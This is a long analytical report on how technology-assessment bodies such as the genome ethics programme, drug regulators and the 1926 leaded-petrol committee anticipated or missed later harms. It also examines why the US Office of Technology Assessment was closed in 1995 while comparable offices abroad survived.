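In 1990 the programme invited proposals on nine subjects, including fairness in the criminal justice system, the ownership and control of genetic information, and testing for "polygenic conditions", which many genes influence. Each of these subjects covers something that later happened, but listing a subject gives much less warning than studying how the harm would come about.

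In April 2018 police in California arrested Joseph DeAngelo, the serial murderer known as the Golden State Killer. They had uploaded a DNA profile from a crime scene to genealogy services and found several of the killer's distant cousins. Genealogists built family trees from the cousins until they reached a man of the right age who had lived in the right places. DeAngelo had never taken a consumer DNA test, which shows that people can be traced through tests taken by relatives they have never met.

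Police searches of genealogy databases have solved many murders, so not everyone regards them as a harm. But they have also led police to the wrong person. In 2014 a partial match made a New Orleans filmmaker, Michael Usry, a suspect in an Idaho murder, because his father had given DNA to a genealogy project years before. A further test cleared him about a month later. In 2019 better genealogical work led police to the real killer.

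Boyer and McEwen write that the ancestry testing industry was "scarcely envisioned in the 1990s", and no funded study from that decade seems to have described a police search of genealogy databases. The first close warning came in 2013, when Melissa Gymrek, Yaniv Erlich and colleagues used public genealogy databases to name nearly 50 people whose genomes were in anonymous research collections. The team included Amy McGuire, an established ELSI researcher. They were concerned about the privacy of research volunteers, but a detective could follow the same steps. Programme-funded researchers began studying police searches directly within months of DeAngelo's arrest. By then, rules could still limit the practice but could not prevent its adoption. Boyer and McEwen still treat it as an open question whether criminal forensics belongs in the programme.

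In 2023 hackers used passwords stolen from other websites to log in to about 14,000 accounts at 23andMe, which sells DNA tests to the public. They used a feature that matched customers with relatives to copy information about 6.9 million people, and offered lists of customers with Jewish and Chinese ancestry for sale. In March 2025 the company filed for bankruptcy, and the genetic data of about 15 million people became an asset that could be sold to pay creditors. More than two dozen states sued to stop a sale without customers' consent. That July a non-profit led by co-founder Anne Wojcicki bought the business for $305 million and promised to keep 23andMe's privacy policy.

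The programme had warned about genetic privacy much earlier. In the early 1990s its Department of Energy branch commissioned studies of how organisations collect and store genetic information, and paid for a model privacy law, drafted by George Annas and colleagues at Boston University. The draft would have given people rights over their stored DNA, including the right in most cases to have a sample destroyed. A version went before the Maryland legislature in 1995, but Congress never passed a general law of this kind. In 2018 James Hazel and Christopher Slobogin, at a centre the programme funds at Vanderbilt University, examined the privacy policies of 90 consumer genetic testing companies and found little or no information in many of them about what happened to genetic data.

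These warnings were about control of the data in general. The programme's researchers do not appear to have predicted the hackers' method, in which one weak password exposed hundreds of other people. Bankruptcy was easier to foresee, because deCODE, an Icelandic company that also sold consumer tests, had gone bankrupt in 2009. The 2008 Act is of limited help to 23andMe's customers, because it forbids health insurers and employers to use genetic data but does not stop a company from selling it.

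Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can have their embryos screened by testing a few cells from each. Clinics have long looked for single genes that cause severe disease. Since about 2019, companies have also offered polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to estimate the risk of conditions such as diabetes. Some companies now rank embryos by predicted intelligence.

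The benefits of embryo selection are easy to exaggerate. If choosing the best-scoring embryo halves the risk of a disease that affects 1 percent of people, it spares one child in 200 from the disease. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the top embryo for intelligence would gain about 2.5 IQ points on average. Critics worry that parents will discard healthy embryos over differences that mean little, and that the practice revives an old ambition to breed better people. Supporters reply that parents are entitled to the information and that even a small reduction in risk is worth having.

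The programme funded studies of eugenics and genetic enhancement from its first years, when many scientists thought them too speculative to be useful. Researchers elsewhere were also writing about embryo testing. *Mapping ethical, legal, and social implications (ELSI) of preimplantation genetic testing (PGT)* counted fewer than ten papers a year worldwide around 2000 and 49 in 2019, though most were not about polygenic scores. Companies were already selling polygenic screening when the genome institute funded a study, led by Gabriel Lázaro-Muñoz and Stacey Pereira, of what patients and doctors think of it. Although the programme had identified the general issue almost thirty years ahead, the United States still has no federal law on which traits parents may select.

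In all three cases the trouble came from businesses or the police. By the late 1990s, however, the programme was concentrating mostly on hospitals and research, a natural choice because its parent institute wanted to bring genetics into medicine.

### Whether funded critics will criticise

People suspected from the start that the project was buying off its critics. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a campaign group, announced that it would not apply for grants, to keep its views independent. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* reports that the philosopher Philip Kitcher later made a similar charge, arguing that a programme inside the project could not produce truly independent criticism.

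Juengst replied that outside experts awarded the grants and that NIH could not dictate conclusions. He quoted a geneticist's remark that the programme "feeds the dogs that bite it", and listed grantees who later criticised the project, including a sociologist who studied how it set priorities and a philosopher who questioned whether genes explain as much as biologists claimed.

Some of the ELSI programme's criticism had consequences. In 1995 a group of ELSI researchers and others recommended that scientists generally get new consent before using stored tissue that could be traced to its donors. Many geneticists protested that this would waste time and money, but many current procedures are based on the recommendations. Geneticists had also hoped to showcase population screening with iron overload, because the disorder has a simple treatment. Research on it instead led to advice against screening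 everyone, partly because the health benefits were uncertain.

The 2008 Act is weaker evidence of the programme's independence than it first appears, because the genome institute also wanted the law. Fear of discrimination was keeping people from volunteering for genetic studies, and the institute's director, Francis Collins, campaigned for the Act. The 2013 Supreme Court ruling against patents on natural human genes is weaker evidence for the same reason. Research the programme funded contributed to a government report that was part of the evidence in the case, but many genome scientists also disliked those patents, and Watson had left NIH in 1992 during a dispute over them.

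A better test of the programme came when its advisers and the institute disagreed. After *The Bell Curve* claimed in 1994 that races differ in intelligence, the working group wanted to publish a rebuttal and fund a book on the genetics of behaviour. Collins, who considered the subject outside the project, vetoed the book, and the institute delayed the rebuttal. Andrews resigned. She later wrote that in one funding round all but one of the grants had gone to studies of two genes that Collins's own group was researching. She was a party to the dispute, but an official review in 2000 also found very few legal, philosophical or economic studies among the grants.

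Individual researchers seem willing to reach conclusions that their funders dislike. Pressure from funders shows more in which subjects get money and which are left out, as the question of the project's own value was from the beginning. Juengst suggested checking whether the opinions of funded and unfunded scholars differed systematically. Nobody seems to have done this on any scale, though it would be the most direct way to settle the argument.

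### Funding and standing in 2025 and 2026

The Department of Energy ended its part of the programme once the first human genome was complete. The NIH part continues at the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which grew out of Watson's office. The 5 percent set-aside came to $23.53 million in 2023, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

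Because the law fixes a minimum share, the programme's funding depends on the institute's budget. The Trump administration's 2026 budget request proposed merging NHGRI with other parts of NIH, and the slides in Hutter (2026), *Director's Update*, show no separate figure for NHGRI in that request. Congress gave the institute $663.2 million anyway, the same as in 2023, so the set-aside is probably still close to $23.5 million. For 2027 the administration has requested $620 million, a cut of about 6.5 percent.

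The programme's standing is less secure than its budget. NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) counts more than 600 projects over 35 years, but records that the institute has lost its communications staff and could not update its website. Researchers were unsure which work on health disparities (differences in health between groups) would fit the administration's priorities. The advisers thought it "imperative" for the institute to tell researchers that it still valued their work and had money for it.

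In May 2026 NHGRI proposed renewing its main calls for research with only minor changes (*Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)*, 2026). The following month it announced plans for another call, listed under the 2028 budget year.

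## Which assessments detected later harms

The genome ethics programme warned of genetic discrimination long before Congress banned it, but had no power to prevent it. Drug regulators can keep a drug off the market, but they approved OxyContin. The table shows, for all six cases, whether assessors named the later harm and whether they had the power to stop it. A harm counts as named only if assessors raised it before the technology came into use.

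| Case | Unit assessed | Power to stop it | Harms named and acted on | Harms named but not acted on | Harms missed | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Policy question | None | Polygraph tests by private employers; some matching of records | Federal polygraph screening; biased automated decisions | Probably online harassment and viral rumours | No duty to check forecasts |
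| Project impact statements | Project | Delay only, through the courts | Oil pipeline in frozen ground, partly thanks to the Act | Allowed by law, but the audits did not count them | Toxic sediment; stray bullets that officials had ruled out | No duty; a few outside audits |
| Breeder reactor statement | Whole programme | None | None that anyone can show | Untestable | Untestable | Impossible for most forecasts, since no industry followed |
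| Recombinant DNA review | Experiment | NIH could withhold funds | None shown; the main fear was a false alarm | Danger to gene therapy volunteers, after the FDA reversed a precaution | Weapons work, which was off the agenda | Tests of early fears; poor reporting of injuries |
| Drug approval | Product | Refusal of approval | Possible harm to a fetus from thalidomide | Heart risk of rofecoxib, for years; addiction to oxycodone | Liver failure from troglitazone; crushed OxyContin tablets | Legal duty, often slow |
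| Genome ethics programme | Research field | None | Discrimination by health insurers and employers | Discrimination by life insurers; weak control of genetic data | Wrong suspects from police searches of genealogy databases | Continuing research grants |

### Direct harms and distant ones

The six cases only partly support the expected pattern, in which assessors do best with direct physical effects, then rare ones, then misuse and marketing, and worst with the effects of wide adoption.

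Assessments succeeded most clearly when the harm was a direct physical effect. Geologists knew that a hot pipe would thaw frozen ground, and engineers could promise to keep the vibration from blasting below a stated limit. But rofecoxib's effect on the heart was also direct, and it stayed in dispute for years because heart attacks are common even among people who don't take the drug. Thalidomide is a more encouraging exception, because the FDA kept it off the U.S. market without having predicted that babies would be born with missing limbs.

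Rare effects fit the expectation best, because trials are too small to reveal them. Nothing in the six cases gets round this in advance.

The pattern weakens further down the list. The FDA misjudged the effects of a sales force and crushed tablets, but the genome programme correctly warned that insurers and employers might misuse genetic tests. In 1981, the Office of Technology Assessment foresaw that computers would collect personal data without people's knowledge and that failures would spread between connected systems. Both problems result from wide adoption and should have been among the hardest to foresee.

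So the expected order fits the record of preventing harms better than the record of identifying them. The institutions that considered society at large had no power to stop anything, while those with a veto or control of funds concentrated on bodily harm and laboratory safety. Six cases are too few to show whether social harms are harder to foresee or whether they mostly fell outside the job of the people who could have acted.

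The social warnings were also easier to get right because they were less specific. A promise to keep vibration under 0.5 inches per second can be broken on the first day of blasting, but a warning that automated systems may contain "subtle biases" gives no date, place or number, so some system was bound to confirm it. An office that lists enough warnings will also get a few right by chance.

### Collections of ignored warnings

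Outside these six cases, much of the evidence comes from histories of things that went wrong. The best-known collection is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. Its first volume, published in 2001, covers fourteen well-known hazards that were understood well enough to judge how governments had dealt with them. One was asbestos. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust injured workers who breathed it. Britain decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later, when asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year there.

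The editors acknowledged two limits of the collection. First, most of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, for example, who wrote the chapter on ozone-depleting chemicals, had discovered the ozone hole. Second, all fourteen hazards were real. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of false alarms, and some pointed to an American publication with about 25. The editors offered to print the strongest half-dozen, but nobody accepted.

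A second volume, published in 2013, includes a chapter on leaded petrol and another on false alarms. According to PreventionWeb, five of its stories show the benefits of responding quickly to a warning, so the collection no longer covers only failures.

Choosing known hazards is a sensible way to study how governments respond to them, but it can't show how often warnings are right. Suppose scientists raise 1,000 alarms and 50 are correct. A historian who studies only the 50 disasters will find a correct early warning before each one, and may conclude that governments should listen more. But a government that acted on all 1,000 alarms would have imposed 950 needless restrictions. The historian would have the same evidence if scientists had raised only 60 alarms and been wrong about ten.

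Hansen and Tickner instead examined 88 alleged false alarms and confirmed only four. They found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, though a handful of publications supplied most of the list. They judged about a third of the cases to be real risks, including acid rain. A federal research programme found that acid rain had damaged some sensitive American forests, especially spruce and fir at high elevations, although two of the books that supplied cases had said it posed little or no threat to the country's forests.

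Only two of the four false alarms involved restricting a product. Saccharin had to carry a warning label, and the FDA was reluctant to allow food irradiation. In the swine flu case the government hurried a vaccine into use, and in the corn blight case the Department of Agriculture decided on planting more corn.

The count does not measure how often warnings are false, because critics chose the 88 cases as examples of bad regulation rather than drawing them from a list of warnings. The critics may also have overlooked less striking cases in which a needless rule stayed on the books.

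The count first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox replied sharply the same year in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), welcoming the attempt to count but objecting that the criteria labelled highly uncertain risks as "real". His examples included treating an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified, and treating the lack of a known safe threshold as evidence of danger. If Cox is right, fewer than a third of the alarms were clearly real. Many of the reclassified alarms would be unsettled rather than false, but the figure of four would look more like a minimum than an estimate.

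A better way to choose cases is to take a representative sample. The political scientist David Vogel had argued that American regulation was stricter than European until about 1990, after which European regulation was stricter. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues replied in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013), citing their own study of 100 representative risks between 1970 and 2004. They found no large shift, and only 5 percent of the risks showed the reversal Vogel described. They attributed the difference to selection bias from studying only the most prominent risks. The same objection applies to the European Environment Agency's collection, though they were not writing about it. Nobody seems to have drawn a comparable sample of early warnings, so the share that came true is unknown.

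### Leaded petrol, 1925 and 1926

The assessors of leaded petrol did careful work and published their doubts, but still cleared a product that went on to harm millions of people. In the early 1920s General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engine knock, in which fuel ignites too early. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. Within two years about a dozen workers who made or handled the concentrated compound had died, some after violent hallucinations.

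Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, was more worried about the general public. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his April 1925 speech, in which he predicted that lead poisoning would come on "so insidiously" that most drivers would be using leaded petrol before citizens or officials noticed the danger.

The makers of tetraethyl lead suspended sales that May, and the Surgeon General called a conference. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), the conference decided that a committee of seven experts would report on the danger to the public, by 1 January if possible, and that only public money would fund the work.

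The committee thought that the factory deaths revealed little about ordinary use, so it looked for people who had already used the fuel for some time. It found them in Ohio, and its staff examined 252 men:

- 36 drivers whose cars used ordinary petrol, and 77 whose cars used leaded petrol
- 21 garage workers and fuel handlers who worked with ordinary petrol, and 57 who worked with leaded petrol
- 61 factory workers with a known and serious exposure to lead dust, whose results would show whether the tests could detect poisoning at all

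This was a good design for its time. Apart from the doctor who took each man's work history, the examiners did not know who belonged to which group. They measured the lead in the men's faeces and looked for stippled red blood cells, a sign that the body is absorbing lead.

The two groups of drivers had almost identical results. Among the garage workers, 15 percent of those who handled leaded petrol excreted more than a set amount of lead, compared with 6 percent of those who didn't. Over 80 percent of the factory workers exceeded that amount. None of the men exposed to leaded petrol had clear symptoms of poisoning. In January 1926 the committee told the U.S. Public Health Service (1926) that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use.

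The absence of symptoms in 134 exposed men could prove little. By the rule of three, the true rate of poisoning could still have been as high as about 2 percent. A larger study of the same kind might not have helped much, because the worst damage was to children's brains and all the subjects were grown men. A child who loses a few points of IQ has no symptoms that a doctor would notice in an examination. Leaded petrol was also still new, and the men had been exposed to it for only about two years.

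The committee knew most of this and warned that widespread use might create conditions "very different from those studied by us", and that even the slight storage of lead it had observed might in time cause chronic disease. It asked for congressional funding so that the Public Health Service could continue the investigation. Its reasoning about lead in street air was weaker. According to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*, a member estimated the amount from a manufacturer's test in which 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. When independent researchers measured the air in the 1960s, they found far more lead.

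The inquiry also did not compare lead with other ways of stopping engine knock, as an impact statement would now have to. Other countries already used alcohol blends, and General Motors' own chemist had praised them in 1921. One committee member, Charles-Edward Winslow, wanted the search for less poisonous additives to continue, but the final report left out his recommendation, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

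Sales resumed, and the Public Health Service never carried out the long-term study. For the next forty years the research came from the industry, chiefly from Robert Kehoe, whose mistaken threshold Collingridge later used as a warning. Kehoe argued that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. By the early 1970s American cars were emitting 200,000 tons of lead a year, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol that decade, and the lead in children's blood fell quickly.

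*Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure. The loss averages two to three points per person, which is too small to notice in an individual.

### Unseen, unheeded and unchecked

Leaded petrol involved three separate failures. The committee's tests did not reveal the harm to the public. Henderson had predicted that harm, but too few people in authority listened. Then, for decades, no independent body checked. In its conclusions, the European Environment Agency similarly distinguishes damage that people did not foresee, and sometimes could not have foreseen, from warnings that they clearly ignored.

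Across the six cases, failure to check is the most common of the three failures. Only drug regulation has a large permanent system for finding harms after adoption, and even there companies are often late with required studies. In the other five cases, checking was patchy, absent or, for the breeder, mostly impossible.

Among known harms, ignored warnings seem to outnumber complete surprises. That holds for both the six cases and the European collection, and the audits of impact statements found very few impacts that nobody had anticipated. But this ranking is much less secure, because a warning leaves a document that historians can find, whereas an unforeseen harm comes to light only if somebody looks for it. The assessment of leaded petrol would have seemed successful to anyone who reviewed it in 1950, because the only people measuring the lead worked for the industry that sold it.

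## Why several assessment bodies were closed and others survived

When Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, members argued about its cost, speed and politics, and about whether other agencies did the same work, rather than about the accuracy of its forecasts, which nobody had systematically checked. Over the next 25 years, three more assessment bodies lost their funding or their main task, while several others with similar duties are still running.

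### The vote to close the Office of Technology Assessment

In November 1994 the Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in forty years, after promising to cut Congress's own spending. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) reports that Senate Republicans wanted to eliminate the Office of Technology Assessment and thought the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of its duties. A few conservatives had already tried to end the office's funding in 1993.

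The proposal to close the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reached the House floor in June 1995, in the yearly bill that funds Congress and its agencies. Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the bill, presented it as a model for the rest of the government. According to the Congressional Record (1995), the bill would eliminate 2,350 jobs, a warehouse, a car park and funding for the House barber and beauty shops. It would also cut the budget of GAO, Congress's auditor, by a quarter over two years. OTA was the only one of Congress's four research agencies that the bill would close.

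Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who chaired the office's board, proposed a compromise. The office would lose about 50 of its 190 jobs, receive $15 million and move into the Congressional Research Service. The House voted 228 to 201 for this plan over the Democrats' proposal for a separate office, but then voted 214 to 213 against adding it to the bill. Democrats protested that the Republican leadership had ignored two Democrats who were still trying to vote. *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), from the American Institute of Physics, describes the uproar that followed. The leaders agreed to cancel the result, and the next day the House adopted the compromise by 220 to 204.

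The roll call in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows that the House passed the amendment, although the Congressional Research Service later wrote that it "was not passed". About 30 Republicans and nearly all the Democrats who voted supported the amendment.

On 20 July 1995, Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, proposed a compromise in the Senate that would give the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) $15 million while the Librarian of Congress planned a merger with GAO and the Government Printing Office, to be complete by 2002. The Senate voted 54 to 45 to set the proposal aside, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). When the two houses negotiated a single bill, the House negotiators conceded to the Senate.

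The office shut on 29 September, before the bill had become law. President Clinton vetoed the first version on 3 October because he did not want Congress to fund itself before funding the rest of the government. Congress then passed the same provisions again, and they took effect in November. The staff worked until the office closed, and Houghton (1995, *In Memoriam*) told the House that committees would receive more than 30 further reports after the closure. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so the office still exists in law but has no money, staff or board.

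### Testing the charges against the office

Closing the office saved little. The office cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself, and Packard's bill was already about $27 million below its spending limit, so Congress could have kept the office and still met its target. Packard's better argument was that members who wanted to shrink the government ought to set an example by starting with their own agencies.

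Defenders replied that the office paid for itself. Representative James Walsh said that its study of a computer purchase by the Social Security Administration had helped save $368 million. That figure probably overstates the office's contribution, because GAO had also found problems with the plan. The closure was not a great success as symbolism either. *Science and Congress*, a long history of the office in the conservative-leaning journal The New Atlantis, reports that the press mostly treated the closure as short-sighted or as the loss of one more congressional perk.

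Critics had accused the office of duplicating other agencies' work since Congress first debated creating it. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, a Democrat, said colleagues kept raising this complaint with him. In 1995 another Democrat, Harry Reid of Nevada, told the Senate that Congress could no longer afford "three Cadillacs". He noted that the office had produced 50 major reports the previous year, while the Congressional Research Service had produced 11,000.

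These were very different kinds of report. An employee who had worked at both agencies told The New Atlantis that anything taking about two weeks used to count as a major project at the research service. According to the Congressional Record, Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican on the office's board, said that 58 percent of the office's staff had doctorates, against 4 percent at GAO, and that GAO had relied on the office for the technical parts of its studies.

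The years after the closure offer better evidence about duplication than either side's figures. If other agencies had been doing the same work, similar studies should have kept appearing. Congress briefly ordered more studies from the National Academies, then returned to its earlier level. GAO published its first technology assessment in 2002 and had published only 16 by the end of 2019. The charge of duplication was therefore largely wrong. The weaker claim that Congress could manage without such studies is harder to dismiss, because most members showed little sign of missing them.

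Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, argued instead that members should talk to scientists directly rather than pay for a middleman. This suits a member who already knows whom to call and what to ask. But a member who calls one physicist about missile defence gets one opinion, and may not learn that other physicists disagree. The office's staff had spent much of their time finding and explaining these disagreements.

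Critics were right that the office delivered reports late. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, complained that they often arrived after Congress had decided. Former staff answered that they mostly studied problems that develop slowly, which one of them compared to termites in the basement. The office could work faster on a narrow question. When Representative Michael Oxley asked in September 1994 what a new wiretapping law would cost telephone companies, it had preliminary results by the following June. The National Academies, one of the proposed replacements, often took longer than the office, so speed was a poor reason for sending the work there.

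Both Packard and Connie Mack, the Florida Republican who led the case for closure in the Senate, pointed out that the office had never studied the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that Congress cancelled in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Packard said that the office had refused to study it, but Hollings said in the Congressional Record (1995) that the committee chairs favoured the project and never asked for a study because they did not want one.

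Neither man offered documents, but Hollings's version fits the way the office worked. Its board or its director could have started a study without a chair's request, but both had good reason not to annoy the chairs. The close control that kept the office acceptable to Congress could also keep it silent about projects that powerful members liked, and its opponents then used that silence as evidence that it was useless.

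### Bias and the missile defence reports

Few Republicans publicly accused the office of bias in 1995, but The New Atlantis concludes that many of them believed it was too liberal. The suspicion went back to the 1970s, when board members could place their own aides on the staff. In 1977 a Republican left the board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy had turned it into a "one-man operation". The next director, Russell Peterson, stopped board members from placing aides on the staff. When a senator threatened to halve the budget in response, Peterson said that the office's credibility mattered more than the size of its budget.

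The staff still leaned left. Some former employees estimated that 80 to 90 percent were Democrats, and others thought that many reports slightly favored federal action over markets. In 1993 John Gibbons, the director for nearly fourteen years, became President Clinton's science adviser and took several senior staff to the White House.

The worst dispute concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, the shield against ballistic missiles that President Reagan proposed in March 1983. In April 1984 the office published a background paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist working under contract who later became Secretary of Defense. Carter examined whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could shoot down Soviet missiles, and judged the chance of a shield working as promised "so remote" that national policy should not be based on it.

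The Pentagon and the White House objected strongly to the paper. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, claimed that the paper disclosed sensitive information and that some of the staff had set out to discredit the missile defence programme. Gibbons asked three outside analysts to review the paper, and they advised against withdrawing it. Heritage replied that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence.

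A fuller report in 1985 was more cautious, though it still gave supporters of the shield little hope. A third report in 1988, about 900 pages long in its classified version, found that the system might at best destroy "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles. Democrats used it to argue for a smaller programme. Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted".

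Other physicists shared the office's doubts. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society estimated that it would take at least ten more years of research to find out whether beam weapons could defend against missiles. The United States has never deployed such weapons in space. Carter's technical judgement therefore looks sound, although it can't be fully checked because nobody built the system.

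The critics had a better case about procedure. The office usually put its papers through an advisory panel, which gave it some protection against this charge, but Carter's paper did not go through one. Skipping that review for a paper on the president's favourite weapons programme was a serious mistake, even though a panel would probably not have changed the paper's physics.

It is hard to say how many votes this resentment cost the office in 1995. Most Republicans voted against the office, but they also had a budget promise to keep and a Speaker who wanted it closed. Heritage itself had written in 1984 that the office's quality controls seemed as careful as those of its sister agencies.

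### The lack of defenders

The office might have survived these charges if more members had needed it. In 1972 Representative Chuck Mosher had assured the House that only committees, not individual members, could request its studies. This kept the workload down but meant that most members never dealt with the office. By 1995 the committee chairs who had relied on it were mostly Democrats who had just lost their posts, and the large class of new Republicans barely knew it existed.

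The Republicans who defended the office had generally worked with it. Houghton, Oxley and Grassley all sat on its board. Orrin Hatch of Utah had quarrelled with Peterson in the late 1970s over a planned study of population growth that mentioned contraception, yet he co-sponsored Hollings's rescue plan. Familiarity seems to have mattered more than ideology among these members, although those who joined the board may have been friendlier to the office from the start.

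The closure should not be treated as inevitable, because the House defeat was by a single vote and was later cancelled. In the Senate, the Hollings plan would have survived if five members had changed sides, though the negotiators could still have dropped it.

### Attempts to bring the office back

Congress could reopen the office simply by funding it and appointing a board. In 2001 Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic representative from New Jersey, found 87 co-sponsors for a bill to restore its funding, almost all of them Democrats. In 2004 Holt tried to give GAO a permanent centre for the same work, but the House rejected the amendment 252 to 115 (AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004)). Another attempt to revive the original office failed in 2018 by 217 to 195, largely along party lines (Defense One's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory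 Office* (2018)). The next year a Democratic House approved $6 million for it, but the final law left the money out.

Republican hostility only partly explains why the office stayed closed. Democrats did not reopen it when they controlled both houses from 2007 to 2010 and in 2021 and 2022. By then GAO was doing some of the office's work, which gave them less reason to bring it back.

GAO's first technology assessment, in 2002, examined the use of fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, and drew on 35 outside experts. The New Atlantis calls it impressive but notes that an external review found it only minimally useful to Congress, perhaps because auditors had little practice in analysing policy choices. GAO then improved its capacity, and in 2019 it set up a separate science and technology team of 49 analysts, which it planned to expand to 140.

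That team depends on GAO's general budget. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting that budget from about $812 million to $415 million. GAO had recently found that the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld money that Congress had approved, so the proposed cut had little to do with technology assessment. But a cut of that size would probably have affected the science team too. The law enacted in November kept the budget at its existing level.

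Draft bills from 2026 would create a permanent technology assessment office and a congressional science adviser. The National Academy of Public Administration had already recommended the adviser in a study that Congress ordered in 2018. The case for a permanent office is that GAO built up its assessment work under instructions in committee reports, without a specific law, and a later Congress could easily withdraw those instructions. But a law offers limited protection. The Office of Technology Assessment has had one since 1972 and still cannot operate, because it has no appropriation.

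### Three other closures

The joint working group of the Human Genome Project's ethics programme ended in 1997. Reviewers had concluded the year before that a part-time group could not both guide the research and develop federal policy. The two agencies replaced it with a group that planned and evaluated the research, while the policy work went to a new committee that advised the health secretary on genetic testing. That committee's successor, which had a broader remit, lasted until 2011, when the health department let it lapse, saying it had dealt with its main topics. The ethics programme's research grants continued throughout.

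The Danish Board of Technology was best known for its consensus conferences, in which a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts for several days and then wrote its own recommendations. The board began in the mid-1980s and became a permanent public body in 1995. In late 2011 a new centre-left government sought to save money by leaving the board's annual grant of about 10 million kroner (roughly $2 million) out of the 2012 budget. Parliament then repealed the law behind the board. The staff carried on as a non-profit foundation that had to find its own projects, many of which the European Union paid for.

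NIH proposed abolishing the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1996. The committee survived for more than twenty years after that, but lost its role in approving gene therapy trials. Jesse Gelsinger's death in a gene therapy trial in 1999 probably made it harder to abolish. In 2018 the heads of NIH and the FDA argued that the committee's reviews now duplicated the FDA's and that gene therapy no longer needed special treatment. NIH stopped the reviews in April 2019, renamed the committee, and assigned it to advise on emerging biotechnologies in general.

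The charge of duplication was much stronger here than against the Office of Technology Assessment. The FDA already had to approve every such trial, and it had hundreds under way. The change ended public discussion of individual trials, because the FDA reviews them mostly in private.

### What the survivors have in common

In a 1995 tribute, Houghton listed Denmark, Britain and Germany among the countries that had copied or adapted the American office. The British and German versions are still open. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology started in 1989 on private donations. Parliament took over its funding in 1993 and made it permanent in 2001. Its main product is a four-page briefing that any member of either house can use.

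The German parliament set up its assessment office in 1990 and hires a research institute in Karlsruhe to run it, usually on a five-year contract. Members from each party group choose the subjects, normally by consensus. At each renewal, parliament has to decide whether it still wants the service.

| Body | Power to stop anything | Main users | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | None | Committee chairs | About $22 million a year | Closed in 1995 |
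| Genome programme's working group | None | Managers of the programme | Small | Disbanded in 1997; others took over its tasks |
| Danish Board of Technology | None | Parliament and the public | About $2 million a year | Lost state funding in 2012; became a foundation |
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | Advised NIH, which could refuse gene therapy trials until 1997 | NIH and researchers | Small | Lost its reviews and its name in 2019 |
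| FDA | Can refuse to approve a drug | Every company that wants to sell one | Billions of dollars a year for the whole agency | Survives |
| British parliamentary office | None | Individual members and committees | Small | Survives |
| German parliamentary office | None | Committees and all party groups | A few million euros a year | Survives |
| GAO's science and technology team | None | Congressional committees | Part of GAO's $812 million | Survives; budget threatened in 2025 |

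An assessment body can survive without legal power. The FDA has such power, since nobody can sell a new drug in the United States without its approval, but the British and German offices have lasted more than thirty years without any power over technology. Legal power also doesn't guarantee survival. Three months after the Office of Technology Assessment closed, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had regulated railways since 1887, and passed its remaining duties to the Surface Transportation Board, the agency that later approved the Utah oil railway. By then Congress had taken away most of the commission's powers, and few companies needed its permission for much.

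Low cost did not protect assessment bodies either. The Danish board was one of the cheapest in the table and still lost its grant, while the FDA, by far the most expensive, has survived. A small budget may even be a weakness, because a government can cut all of it without upsetting many people.

It is harder to judge how much cross-party support helps an assessment body survive. The German office has it by design, and the British one serves members of every party. But the Office of Technology Assessment had a board split evenly between the parties, and most Republicans still voted to close it. The government that ended the Danish body's grant was led by Social Democrats, so the threat does not come only from the political right. Equal seats on a board seem to matter less than whether ordinary members of each party use the work.

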